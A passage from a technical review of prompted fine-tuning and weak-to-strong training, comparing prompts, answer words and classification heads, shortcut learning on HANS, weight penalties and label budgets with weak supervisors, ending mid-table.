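Gao, Fisch and Chen built on PET soon after it appeared, and later researchers reused their hand-written templates. *PERFECT* (Karimi Mahabadi, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2022) used patterns from them and others to compare fine-tuning with an ordinary classification head and fine-tuning with patterns and answer words on 12 datasets. It fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa on 16 examples per class and left out PET's labelling of extra data. Accuracy averaged just under 70% with the ordinary head and about 73% with patterns and answer words.

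The small difference combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. On film and product reviews, where "It was great" is a natural continuation, the answer words added about eight points. They did eight points worse than the head at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and slightly worse at sorting questions by type and telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the advantage of prompts in number of labels. They trained the same RoBERTa model with a classification head and with prompts, on amounts of data from 10 examples to the full dataset, in 1,892 runs. This gave two curves of accuracy against number of labels. The horizontal distance between the curves at a given accuracy is the number of extra labels needed to reach that accuracy with a head. They averaged this distance to get the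 number of labels a prompt is worth.

To see how much of this value came from the answer words, they also replaced words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, which say nothing about the classes until training gives them a meaning. The table shows the advantage over an ordinary head, in labelled examples, with standard deviations:

| Task | Prompt with real answer words | Prompt with first names |
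|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| MultiRC (questions with several possible answers) | 384 ± 378 | 309 ± 320 |
| COPA (commonsense reasoning) | 288 ± 242 | not tested |
| RTE (implication, small dataset) | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| WSC (commonsense reasoning) | 281 ± 137 | not tested |
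| CB (implication, very small dataset) | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

On MNLI, which has nearly 400,000 examples, the prompt helped almost as much when the answer words were first names. On the two small implication datasets, most or all of the benefit disappeared. The model can apparently learn what an answer word stands for, but only with enough labels. On WiC, even the best prompt did worse than a classification head.

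Le Scao and Rush's method probably makes prompts look more effective than they are. They used the best pattern for each task, and at each amount of data they took the best score reached so far. Both choices require correct labels. However, they found that the choice of pattern usually mattered less than random variation between training runs, so picking the best pattern may have had little effect.

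The number of labels a prompt is worth also doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Another 280 labels greatly improve a head trained on 50 but barely improve one trained on 5,000. Weak-to-strong experiments often use thousands of labels, so the prompt's advantage there would probably be a small difference in accuracy, if any. The prompt could still affect which concept the model follows, even if average accuracy barely changes.

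### When fine-tuning leaves the features alone

A model with hundreds of millions of weights could fit a few dozen labels in many ways, most of them useless. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) propose an explanation for why prompted fine-tuning usually finds a good one. If the prompt already makes the model fairly good at the task, training only has to change it a little, and small changes to a large network follow simple rules.

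The account has two conditions. Each update must be small enough that its effect on the output *f* is close to linear. The gradient of the output, a list that shows how much each weight affects it, must also stay about the same throughout training. When both hold, a training step on the labelled review *x′* changes the output for another review *x* by about

−η χ K(x, x′)

Here η is the learning rate, and χ is the push from the label, the same q − y as before. *K* is the kernel, which measures how similar the two reviews' gradients were in the pretrained model:

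K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Pretraining and the prompt determine in advance which reviews count as similar, and the labels determine only how far training moves the model's predictions for each group. With a prompt about how the meal was, two complaints about rude waiters presumably have similar gradients, even if only one mentions the decor. Training on a correct label for one would then also improve the prediction for the other.

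Malladi and colleagues tested this with the smaller version of RoBERTa on 14 tasks, using Gao and colleagues' templates and 16 or 64 examples per class. They replaced training with a classifier built only from the kernel, which came close to the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 tasks. On eight of those, fine-tuning also met both conditions, judged by thresholds the researchers had to pick by hand. When they used an ordinary head instead of a prompt, the kernel classifier fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only three, even though the head had already been trained before the comparison.

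The kernel classifier fails mostly on tasks with awkward prompts. The template for sorting questions by type was little more than a colon, and with 16 examples per class the kernel classifier scored 56%, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. In the implication tasks, inserting "Maybe" between two unrelated sentences produces ungrammatical text. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a poor prompt forces the model to change its features more. This doesn't fully explain the implication tasks, because the pretrained model was already well above chance on two that the kernel couldn't solve.

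They also prove that very wide networks meet the two conditions if the task is "natural", meaning that with a suitable prompt, the push χ shrinks to zero on every example as the network gets wider, because a better model needs less correction. A random head can't satisfy this because it starts out wrong however good the model beneath it is.

Wrong labels can't satisfy the theorem's condition either. If the model correctly gives almost no probability to "great" for the lobster review, a weak label of "great" pushes with nearly the maximum strength of 1, and the push gets stronger as the model improves. The theorem therefore doesn't cover weak labels whose mistakes the student can recognize. Malladi and colleagues' experiments used the datasets' own labels, so they don't show whether the features would still stay fixed with such weak labels.

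Even if the features stay fixed during fine-tuning, the model may not learn the intended concept. A kernel can treat two reviews as similar because both mention decor, as well as because both are complaints, so weak labels could teach the model to classify by ambiance instead of sentiment. To prevent this, the prompt would have to make reviews with the same sentiment more similar than reviews with the same subject. Researchers can measure whether a given prompt does this before they train the model.

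### Templates that mean nothing

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, found that models often learned just as fast with irrelevant or misleading templates as with instructive ones. This suggests that the templates did not work by telling the model what to do. The study tested more than 30 hand-written templates and 13 sets of answer words on tasks about whether one sentence implies another. The answer words mattered more than the templates, and their effect overrode the meaning of the prompt as a whole for every model and dataset in the few-shot experiments. Zero-shot tests of instruction-trained models gave mixed results.

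A gain from prompted training is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the instruction. The model might also stop using it during training. If every training input contains the same template, the template can't help the model tell positive examples from negative ones, so the loss doesn't reward continuing to use it. An instruction can affect where training starts, but after that the model learns mainly from the labels.

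Besides meaning, a template may supply a place to read out the answer. RoBERTa was pretrained to predict words at masked gaps, whereas an ordinary classification head reads from a special token at the start of the text. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues built a classifier that kept the gap but had no pattern or answer words. Each class got new label vectors, initialized as random numbers close to zero. With all the model's weights trained, this classifier averaged 74.7% on the 12 datasets, about five points above the ordinary head and two above the average hand-written prompt. It also used a different loss and assigned each test input to the class with the nearest average representation, so the gap may not explain all of the improvement.

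Their main version trained small added layers instead of the whole model and averaged 75.6%. On single-sentence tasks, it scored 81.1% when its label vectors started from real answer words and 81.6% when they started from random values. A random start was therefore no handicap in this design with 16 examples per class, which counts against the argument that training a new head wastes labels on finding a direction.

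Rieger, Ruckdeschel and Wiedemann (2024), in *PETapter*, found a larger role for the pattern. They sorted sentences from German news articles about arms deliveries to Ukraine into claims and arguments, for and against. The table gives scores for a multilingual RoBERTa model trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. The scores are macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the four classes:

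| Setup | 10 examples | 100 examples | 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, suitable answer words | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Pattern, shuffled answer words | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| No pattern, suitable answer words | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| No pattern, shuffled answer words | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary head | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

With 100 examples, shuffling the answer words made almost no difference, whereas removing the pattern lowered performance by about 14 points. Rieger and colleagues removed the pattern, while Webson and Pavlick replaced it with other text, so their seemingly opposite results are not directly comparable. Having a pattern could matter more than its wording. Answer words may also matter most when there are very few labels, as Le Scao and Rush's results on small datasets suggest, though shuffling the words did little harm to the German classifier even with 10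 examples.

The restaurant supervisor could therefore speed up learning by adding "Was this diner satisfied?" to every training input, without ensuring that the model learns to predict satisfaction. Adding "Does the review mention the ambiance?" or a sentence about the weather might work just as well. To find out whether the question's meaning affects what the model learns, researchers would have to train a model with each template on labels that fit both rules, then test the models on reviews like the one about the lobster.

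All the models in these training experiments are small by today's standards, and RoBERTa was not trained to follow instructions. Prompted models can now make much better use of a written rule, as GPT-6 Sol did in the sorting experiments. That result shows that a recent model can use an instruction at the start of training, but not whether it still does after training on several thousand labels.

### Training on imperfect labels

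None of these comparisons between prompts and heads used labels from a weak supervisor. A direct test would train two copies of a strong student on the same weak labels, one with meaningful answer words and the other with a new head, and score them only on inputs where the intended and rival concepts disagree. Existing results with imperfect labels address the question less directly.

PET's final classifier learns from labels that other models produced, many of them wrong. With 10 correct labels for Yelp, the combined prompted models classified 51.7% of reviews correctly, and the classifier trained on their soft labels reached 52.9%. It was also more accurate than the combined models on the other three English datasets, by between half a point and just over one point. It had an ordinary classification head and no prompt pattern, so a student model doesn't need a prompt to improve slightly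 on imperfect labels. However, it was no larger than the models that produced its labels, and the soft labels included those models' uncertainty.

Schick and Schütze also repeated the labelling over several generations. In each round, a random selection of the prompted models labels new examples for the others, favouring examples they are confident about, and the training sets grow fivefold. The method works even without human labels, in which case the prompt provides the concept and the models' own labels only refine it. On AG's News, a set of news stories sorted into four topics, this version reached 87.5% accuracy, slightly more than an ordinary head trained on 1,000 correct labels.

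The training set has to grow gradually. When Schick and Schütze skipped two generations and had the early models label thousands of examples at once, accuracy fell. They suspect that labelling so much so early filled the training set with mistakes. If so, starting from a good prompt did not fully protect the later models from bad labels.

OpenAI's chess experiments had a similar result. The student models had no classification head and learned to write the next move as text, yet after five passes over a much weaker model's moves, some performed worse than the zero-shot model.

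## How training on more labels overrides the prompt

A prompted model can start with the right concept and lose it during training. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) trained the 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa on increasing numbers of labels and tested it on examples where the intended concept and a rival concept give different answers. As the number of labels grew, the model relied more on a shortcut it had partly avoided before any training.

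### A shortcut based on shared words

In the main task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One test pair is "The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the managers resigned, not the scientist. A model that answers "implied" whenever the words match gets this pair wrong.

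The same shortcut gives the right answer for "The actors that danced saw the author" and "The actors saw the author", and pairs like this are much more common in the training data. In their survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) attribute this to crowdworkers, who seem to have written many of the implied sentences by deleting words from the original.

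Utama and colleagues' pattern put a question mark and the gap between the two sentences, and the answer words were "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". They trained on 16 to 512 examples per class, with five random samples at each size. The training examples came from three datasets, each of which has a companion test in which shared words mislead:

- MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, has HANS, which contains the pair about the managers.
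- QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, has PAWS. One of its pairs asks who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama, then swaps the names.
- SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs, has the Scramble Test, with pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and its reverse.

### Before and after 512 examples per class

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for QQP and PAWS, where it gives F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. The last row shows the remedy that Utama and colleagues propose, which penalizes changes to the weights.

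| | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt, 512 per class | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| New classification head, 512 per class | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |
| Prompt and weight penalty, 512 per class | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |

During training, accuracy rose by 33 points on MNLI but fell by nearly eight on HANS. Half of the HANS pairs are true implications, so a model that always predicts implication when the sentences share words scores 50%. The trained model did almost exactly this on one part of HANS, where the second sentence may reuse words from the first in any order. It classified all the true implications correctly, but fewer than 10% of the false ones.

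Some of the untrained model's resistance to the shortcut may have been uncertainty. HANS has only two answers, "implied" and "not implied", so Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of "Maybe" and "No" to get the probability of "not implied". An undecided model, which gave each of the three words a probability of one third, would therefore answer "not implied" every time. But uncertainty alone can't raise the score above 50%, so the model had some real ability to tell these pairs apart, and it lost more than half of its margin above 50% in training.

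After training on 512 examples per class, the model with the prompt still did slightly better than the model with a new classification head on all six tests. The gap was only two or three points on the HANS and PAWS tests, and on Scramble both models were close to guessing.

The wording of the template hardly affected accuracy after training. Besides their own template, Utama and colleagues tried three that Gao and colleagues had generated automatically, with odd answer words such as "Fine", "Plus" and "Otherwise". Across the four templates, MNLI accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 51.1% before training and from 83.9% to 84.4% after. HANS accuracy fell from about 62% with each template to between 52.7% and 56.0%. None of these templates warned the model about shared words, so the comparison doesn't show whether the effect of a warning would have lasted. Three other models, smaller or older than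 this one, also lost accuracy on HANS, falling to about 50%.

### Why correct labels did not protect the concept

All the labels in these experiments came from the datasets, not from a weak supervisor. On the Bayesian account, correct labels should favour the intended concept, since it fits all of them and the shortcut doesn't. One explanation for the drop is that the model's own version of the concept was poor. Before training, it judged only about half of the MNLI pairs correctly. When the two sentences in a pair share many words, "implied" is nearly always the right answer, so the shortcut predicted those labels better than the model's own judgement did.

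The training sets also contained very few examples that could distinguish entailment from word overlap. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that in only 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs does the second sentence use only words from the first but not follow from it. At that rate, a random sample of 512 examples per class contains about three such pairs, and a sample of 16 per class usually contains none.

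More labels can undo the damage that a few hundred did, as long as enough of them are correct and contradict the shortcut. Tu and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa model on all of MNLI, with an ordinary classification head and no prompt, and it reached 77.1% on HANS. They then removed pairs that contradict the shortcut, starting with those that share the most words. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm.

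The number of examples needed depends on the pattern. Of the 364,000 question pairs in QQP, 247 are different questions with exactly the same words, and no model trained on QQP did well on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples each from HANS and PAWS, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer and have more complicated grammar.

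It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from fine-tuning itself. Du and colleagues describe a comparison in which GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did slightly worse than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and QQP but better on most of the HANS and PAWS tests. GPT-3 is far larger, so this doesn't isolate the effect of prompting. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same number of examples. It found that fine-tuned models can generalize well to such tests. Training on a few examples therefore risks a drop like the one on HANS but doesn't always cause one.

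### Tying the weights to their starting values

Utama and colleagues treat the drop as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability while it trains on something new. Their remedy penalizes the model for moving its weights away from their pretrained values:

loss = α × (loss on the labels) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight during training, θᵢ\* is its pretrained value, and λ, which Utama and colleagues set to 5,000, controls the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over the model's weights. An older method, elastic weight consolidation, protects each weight according to how much it matters for the original task, but it needs examples from that task to estimate this. Their simpler version treats all weights alike, so it needs no pretraining data.

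The labels' share of the weight, α, rises along an S-shaped curve during training and passes one half 60% of the way through. In a run of 1,000 steps with the paper's settings, the labels would have about 0.2% of the weight at the first step and 98% at the last. The penalty therefore dominates early on, and the model has changed only a little by the time the labels outweigh it.

With 512 examples per class, the penalty recovered about two thirds of the loss on HANS and about a third of the loss on PAWS and Scramble. Ordinary performance fell by 1.6 points on MNLI and by about half a point on the other two datasets. On HANS, the penalty helped most with around 32 examples per class and on the pairs that reuse words in any order, where the untrained model had done best.

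Freezing part of the network worked less reliably. When Utama and colleagues froze the lowest 18 layers, scores on HANS and PAWS improved about as much as with the penalty, but Scramble fell to 45.3% and MNLI to 76.5%. Freezing six or 12 layers raised scores on PAWS but left those on HANS about the same or slightly lower.

The penalty keeps the model close to its behavior before training, regardless of the prompt or the intended concept. This helps only if the prompted model already tended toward the intended concept. If it had used the shortcut by default, the same penalty would have preserved the shortcut. In Somerstep and colleagues' analysis, a similar penalty produces a compromise between the teacher's errors and the student's starting point, which may explain why the recovery was only partial.

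### When the labels are wrong in a systematic way

In MNLI, the examples that distinguish the two concepts were rare but correctly labeled, so more data eventually helped. In the restaurant case, the weak supervisor mislabels most such examples, so ten times as many labels would include ten times as many that favor the wrong concept. A prompt's advantage would probably fade at least as fast as it did on HANS, and would not recover with more data. Utama and colleagues did not test this, but the weak-to-strong experiments show what happens to a student during such training.

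Burns and colleagues found that students' accuracy rose and then fell mainly when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The fall often began well before the student had seen the whole training set once. Ordinary overfitting comes from memorizing examples over repeated passes, but these students had seen each example at most once, so they must have been learning tendencies of the supervisor that also applied to new inputs.

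Experimenters with correct labels can find the best moment to stop training. Stopping then, rather than at the end of training, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, and by 15 points on the language benchmarks. Experimenters without correct labels can stop when the student agrees best with held-out weak labels, but on the benchmarks this gave a PGR about 10 points lower than the ideal stop did. This stop presumably comes too late, because agreement with the supervisor keeps rising while the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the confidence loss reduced the ideal stop's advantage over the weak-label stop from 15 points with naive fine-tuning to about five.

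How soon a student starts to decline depends on the kind of errors in its labels. Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different errors. Students often kept improving throughout training when labels were flipped at random, but when the longest inputs had their labels flipped, students overfitted much faster than they did with a real weak model's errors. A rule based on length is easy to learn, as is one based on mention of ambiance. In a simpler experiment, the student did barely better than its supervisor, a linear classifier that it could imitate perfectly because the classifier used only some of the features available to the student.

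Burns and colleagues also put the weak label into every input by adding "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", according to the supervisor's answer, followed by "What do you think?" The average PGR of naive fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. This is an extreme case of framing, but it shows that training doesn't weaken every framing. Training didn't teach the students to ignore the added sentence, because following it always produced the rewarded answer.

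### Which inputs the supervisor labels

Examples that break the tie are useful, but *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* gives a reason to expect that collecting more of them and having the weak supervisor label them will backfire. The paper studies image tasks in which the background usually goes with the label, such as water behind waterbirds. The minority of images in which the background doesn't go with the label break the tie.

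Let *s* be the share of minority images in the supervisor's training data, *u* the share in the data it labels for the student, and *t* the share in the test. The paper works out the average errors for a linear model. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of data and represents the background in a way unrelated to the supervisor's. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

supervisor: *p* + *R* (*t* − *s*)²

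student: 1 + *R* (*u* − *s*)²

where *p* is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the background, and *R* measures how far apart that representation places the two groups. Suppose *p* is 3 and *R* is 30, the supervisor trained on 10% minority images, and the test is balanced. The supervisor's error is 3 + 30 × 0.16 = 7.8. A student whose data also has 10% minority images has an error of 1. If its data is balanced instead, the error rises to 5.8, because the supervisor has labelled many more images of the kind it knows least about. A mismatch can even make the student worse than its supervisor. With *s* at 40% and *u* at 10%, the supervisor's error is 3.3 and the student's is 3.7.

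The same pattern appeared in experiments on four image datasets, which used pretrained networks with only the final classifier trainable. As the student's data became more balanced, the student's advantage over the supervisor shrank if the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and grew if the supervisor had learned from balanced data. So the plan to collect more unusual inputs seems sound only if the supervisor can label them well.

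The theory describes a milder fault than the restaurant supervisor's. Its supervisors make mistakes because they have too few examples. With unlimited data they would learn the right rule, whereas a supervisor that treats ambiance as what matters would keep making the same mistakes. Neither the theory nor the experiments involve prompts.

As a remedy, the paper also proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with a label less than usual. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, selecting confident examples helped partly by discarding minority images, which made the student's data more like the data the supervisor was trained on. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss without this selection on their own tasks and found no improvement.

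### What makes a prompt's influence last

Training on fewer labels preserves a prompt's influence better than training for fewer steps. Utama and colleagues varied the two separately. With a fixed set of examples, accuracy on false implications dropped almost at once and then levelled off, however long training continued. A model trained on 32 examples per class kept more of its accuracy on HANS than one that made a single pass over 512 per class, even though both trained for the same number of steps. This agrees with the rough count, in which each new label adds evidence and a repeated one adds none. Using fewer labels also lowers ordinary accuracy, which kept rising until about 512 examples per class.

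Early stopping is harder to recommend in general. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes over the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The rare pairs that contradict the shortcut took longest to learn, so stopping early would have lost their benefit. With a weak supervisor, stopping early helps if the labels that take longest to learn are the mistakes, as they seem to be in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The best time to stop therefore depends on whether the exceptions are labelled correctly, which we cannot tell from ordinary accuracy. Even early stopping may come too late, since Du and colleagues cite evidence that reading comprehension models pick up a shortcut within the first few training steps.

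None of these studies penalised distance from the pretrained weights while training on a weak supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues tried related methods, including stronger weight decay, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. None gave a clear improvement, but the trials were preliminary and involved little tuning. Weight decay normally pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so it is a poor substitute for Utama and colleagues' penalty. Burns and colleagues say such methods could matter more when the student can easily imitate its supervisor, which is also when the prompt's influence most needs protecting.

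Examples that separate the shortcut from the intended task are the most effective of these measures when their labels are right, and researchers can find them without knowing the shortcut in advance. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) first trained a simple model that ignores word order and noted which examples it failed to learn or later forgot. Training BERT further on only those examples raised its HANS accuracy by about eight points, to 70.5%, and slightly lowered its MNLI accuracy.

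In the restaurant sample, a simple model would probably learn the ambiance rule and fail on the four reviews whose labels break it. All four labels are right about the diner's satisfaction, so training on them would push the student towards the intended concept. But a real supervisor would also make some random mistakes, and the simple model would fail on those too, so someone would have to check the selected reviews by hand. That is far less work than checking all the labels.

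## Keeping example prompts in place while training on weak labels

A trainer can keep worked examples before every training input. Mallen and Belrose did this with two weakly labelled examples. Their student model needed fewer labels to reach a given accuracy, and at one budget its accuracy was five percentage points higher. The experiment provides much less evidence about which concept the student learned.

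### Spending a fixed budget on labels

Someone who wants to train a classifier can pay experts for a few good labels or buy many weak ones for less each. Mallen and Belrose ask how to divide a fixed budget between the two. They set the price of a good label at 1, and in their main comparison a weak label costs 0.10. A budget of 65 then buys 65 good labels, 650 weak ones, or some mixture.

For each budget and each way of dividing it, the procedure runs as follows:

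1. Fine-tune Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the supervisor, on 8,000 correctly labelled examples for three passes. Have it label those examples and up to 50,500 new ones.
2. Put two weakly labelled examples in front of every input. (For ordinary training, leave this step out.)
3. Give Llama-3 8B, the student, a new classification head with random weights, and train it on the weak labels. Stop when it no longer improves on held-out weak labels.
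4. Train it further on a separate set of examples with good labels, and stop in the same way, now using held-out good labels.
5. Test it on a balanced set of new examples with correct labels.

If the whole budget goes to one kind of label, the student skips the stage that uses the other kind. The held-out labels count towards the budget, but the 8,000 correct labels in the first step do not, since they would cost more than the largest budget in the comparison. Leaving them out is fair if the supervisor stands in for a cheap source that already exists, such as a non-expert. Anyone who had to build the supervisor would need to include their cost.

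With the restaurant reviews, a training input might look like this:

```
Lovely candlelight, and the fish was superb.
1
We waited an hour for cold soup.
0
Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter.
```

The student has to predict the supervisor's label for the last review, which is 1 because the review mentions the decor. The two examples show that the task is to sort reviews into two classes. Their labels fit both sentiment and mention of ambiance, so they don't show which rule is meant.

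### What two examples added

The main comparison covers three tasks, all with two classes: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and CosmosQA (reading comprehension that requires common sense). The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Budget | Ordinary training | With two examples in every prompt | Share of weak labels in the best mixture |
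|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60 ± 3 | 63 ± 7 | 100% |
| 65 | 70 ± 2 | 75 ± 2 | 100% |
| 257 | 77 ± 2 | 77 ± 3 | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82 ± 2 | 84 ± 1 | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87 ± 1 | 88 ± 1 | 0% |

The prompted student never did worse, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The five-point gap at a budget of 65 is about three standard errors, and the others are all less than two. Each figure is also for the best mixture of labels the budget allowed, which a buyer might not find without correct labels to test on.

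The best mixture of weak and good labels depends on the budget. A small budget buys too few good labels to train on, so the student learns more from many weak ones. Once the student has learned most of what it can from weak labels, additional money is better spent on good ones. When the budget is large enough to buy about a thousand good labels, adding weak ones helps little or not at all.

Mallen and Belrose repeated the comparison with weak labels priced at 0.01, which makes them almost free. A budget of 65 then buys 6,500 weak labels instead of 650. With ordinary training, the best accuracy from weak labels alone rose from 70% to 74%. With the two examples in the prompt, it stayed at 75%. The examples therefore improved the student's accuracy about as much as using ten times as many weak labels.

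The prompt seems mainly to have made learning faster. The prompted and ordinary students ended up within a point of each other, but the prompted student should have levelled off well above the ordinary one if the examples had protected it from the supervisor's mistakes. Le Scao and Rush's measurements are consistent with this, since the templates they tested also reduced the number of labels needed.

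The gap between ordinary and prompted training is larger when weak labels cost 0.50. At a budget of 257, ordinary training reached 63 ± 4% and prompted training reached 73 ± 10%. However, the spread between runs is as large as the gap. The prompted student also did best when trained only on good labels, so the result isn't evidence about learning from weak ones.

Few-shot prompting without any training scored 58 ± 5%, where guessing gives 50%. A larger budget didn't help, because long prompts run into limits of memory and context length. When the budget covered at most ten weak examples, the untrained model scored only 52 ± 4%. Two examples alone can therefore have improved its answers very little, even though they helped it learn. Llama-3 8B began near chance on these tasks and had little ability to lose, unlike the prompted model in the experiments on shared words, which already had some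 of the right ability and lost it.

Prompting was still best for the smallest budgets, because a dozen labels are too few to split into a training set and a held-out set. Mallen and Belrose doubt that this would hold for tasks unlike the model's pretraining text.

They also tried two changes to ordinary training that don't alter the prompt. The first, the confidence loss, had worked very well for OpenAI's largest students, but here it usually did slightly worse than ordinary training and never beat it by more than a point. The second was to buy good labels for the examples the student was least certain about after the weak stage. At a budget of 257, this reached 79 ± 1%, two points more than either method in the table. The drawback is that the experts can't start work until the first stage of training is over. Nobody has yet combined buying labels this way with the two examples, though Mallen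 and Belrose suggest it could work.

### Wrong labels in the prompt and wrong labels in training

In a separate experiment, Mallen and Belrose varied the number of examples in the prompt, the quality of the examples' labels, and the quality of the labels used for training. The quality of the training labels mattered a great deal, but the number of examples and the quality of their labels made little difference. They used two weakly labeled examples for the main comparison because more examples or better labels weren't worth the extra cost.

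If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, about half of all pairs of examples contain at least one wrong label, so a student that inferred the rule afresh from each pair would often go wrong. The student doesn't need to infer it this way, because the rule behind the training labels is the same whichever two examples precede the input. On this reading, the training labels determine how the student does the task, since its weights can learn the rule over hundreds of updates. The examples in the prompt only have to indicate what kind of question is being asked, which even randomly labelled examples can do for an untrained model.

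The labels of two unrelated examples also reveal almost nothing about the answer to the next input, so relying on them doesn't help the student during training. By contrast, the opinion that OpenAI added to every input revealed the answer.

A small synthetic experiment had a similar result. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) trained networks to label a new point after a series of labelled ones. When 40% of the labels in the series were flipped but the labels to be predicted were correct, the network still reached perfect accuracy on clean test points. When the labels to be predicted were noisy too, some networks with high-dimensional inputs failed altogether.

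The quality of the examples does matter when they are the student's only source of information about the rule. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on many different decision problems, with sample runs in each prompt. On the shortest problems, the model's decisions fell 3–5% short of the best possible when the sample runs came from an optimal player, and around 20% short when they came from a player who moved at random. On longer problems the difference was smaller, with decisions falling roughly 15% short with the optimal player's runs and 20% short with the random player's. Training on more problems did not remove the need for good examples, presumably because the weights could not store the solution to a problem the model had not seen.

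Weak labels in the prompt are therefore probably acceptable when a company trains one student for one task, but probably not when it trains a general classifier that must pick up each customer's task from the examples.

### Salience and other explanations

Mallen and Belrose suggest that the method works "likely because it increases the salience of the task in the model's activations". This is plausible if, as they argue, fine-tuning on these tasks draws out knowledge the model already has. Their evidence is that a few dozen or a few hundred questions are enough to improve its answers to unrelated ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* supports this view. It found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap, and so few parameters can hold little new knowledge. If the knowledge is already there,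 anything that makes it easier to draw out should reduce the number of labels needed.

But the experiment measured accuracy, not salience, and the gain could have other explanations. The examples show the format and the set of labels, which might help the new head learn the task without making the concept more salient. They also lengthen the input, so the model does more computation before it answers. And if each input is paired with different examples on later passes, the student trains on more varied data, which often helps regardless of what the added text means.

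The ablation doesn't separate these accounts. The quality of the examples' labels made little difference, as one would expect whether the examples name the task or only supply format or variety. Adding more examples had only a small effect, which is slight evidence against salience, unless two are enough to identify a familiar task. Controls with unrelated examples of the same length, or with inputs but no labels, would help. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025), which trains models to mark spans of text, includes part of such a design. It compares training with and without demonstrations and trains models on prompts with no instruction, but it doesn't involve a weak supervisor.

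Linear probes would provide the most direct check. If the examples make the intended concept more salient, a probe should predict the concept more accurately from the model's activations when the examples are in the prompt, before any training on weak labels. The probe's accuracy should also improve most on the tasks where the prompt most reduces the number of labels needed.

### Raising salience without a prompt

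Burns and colleagues tried another way to raise salience on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, where students had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies word by word, without using data on which replies people preferred. The text included the replies that people ranked worst, so this step should not have revealed the preferences.

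The extra step raised PGR by about 10–20%, which must mean percentage points, because the step and stopping at the ideal moment together brought PGR to 30–40%. The ceiling model went through the same step, so the gain isn't just from giving the student preparation that the ceiling lacked. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so a student that learns to predict good replies may learn something about quality that no weak supervisor could have taught it.

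The idea goes back to a finding that training a language model on online reviews gives it a clear internal representation of sentiment. This is only partly reassuring for the restaurant supervisor, because the reviews also often mention candles and wallpaper, and a model that learns to predict the reviews has to track those details too. Training on a task's text could make every concept in it more salient, including the rival concept.

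Burns and colleagues also measured salience directly, using linear probes on the student's final layer. The figures are average accuracies over some of their language tasks, and all three rely on correct labels:

| Student | What it learned from correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | A linear probe | 72% |
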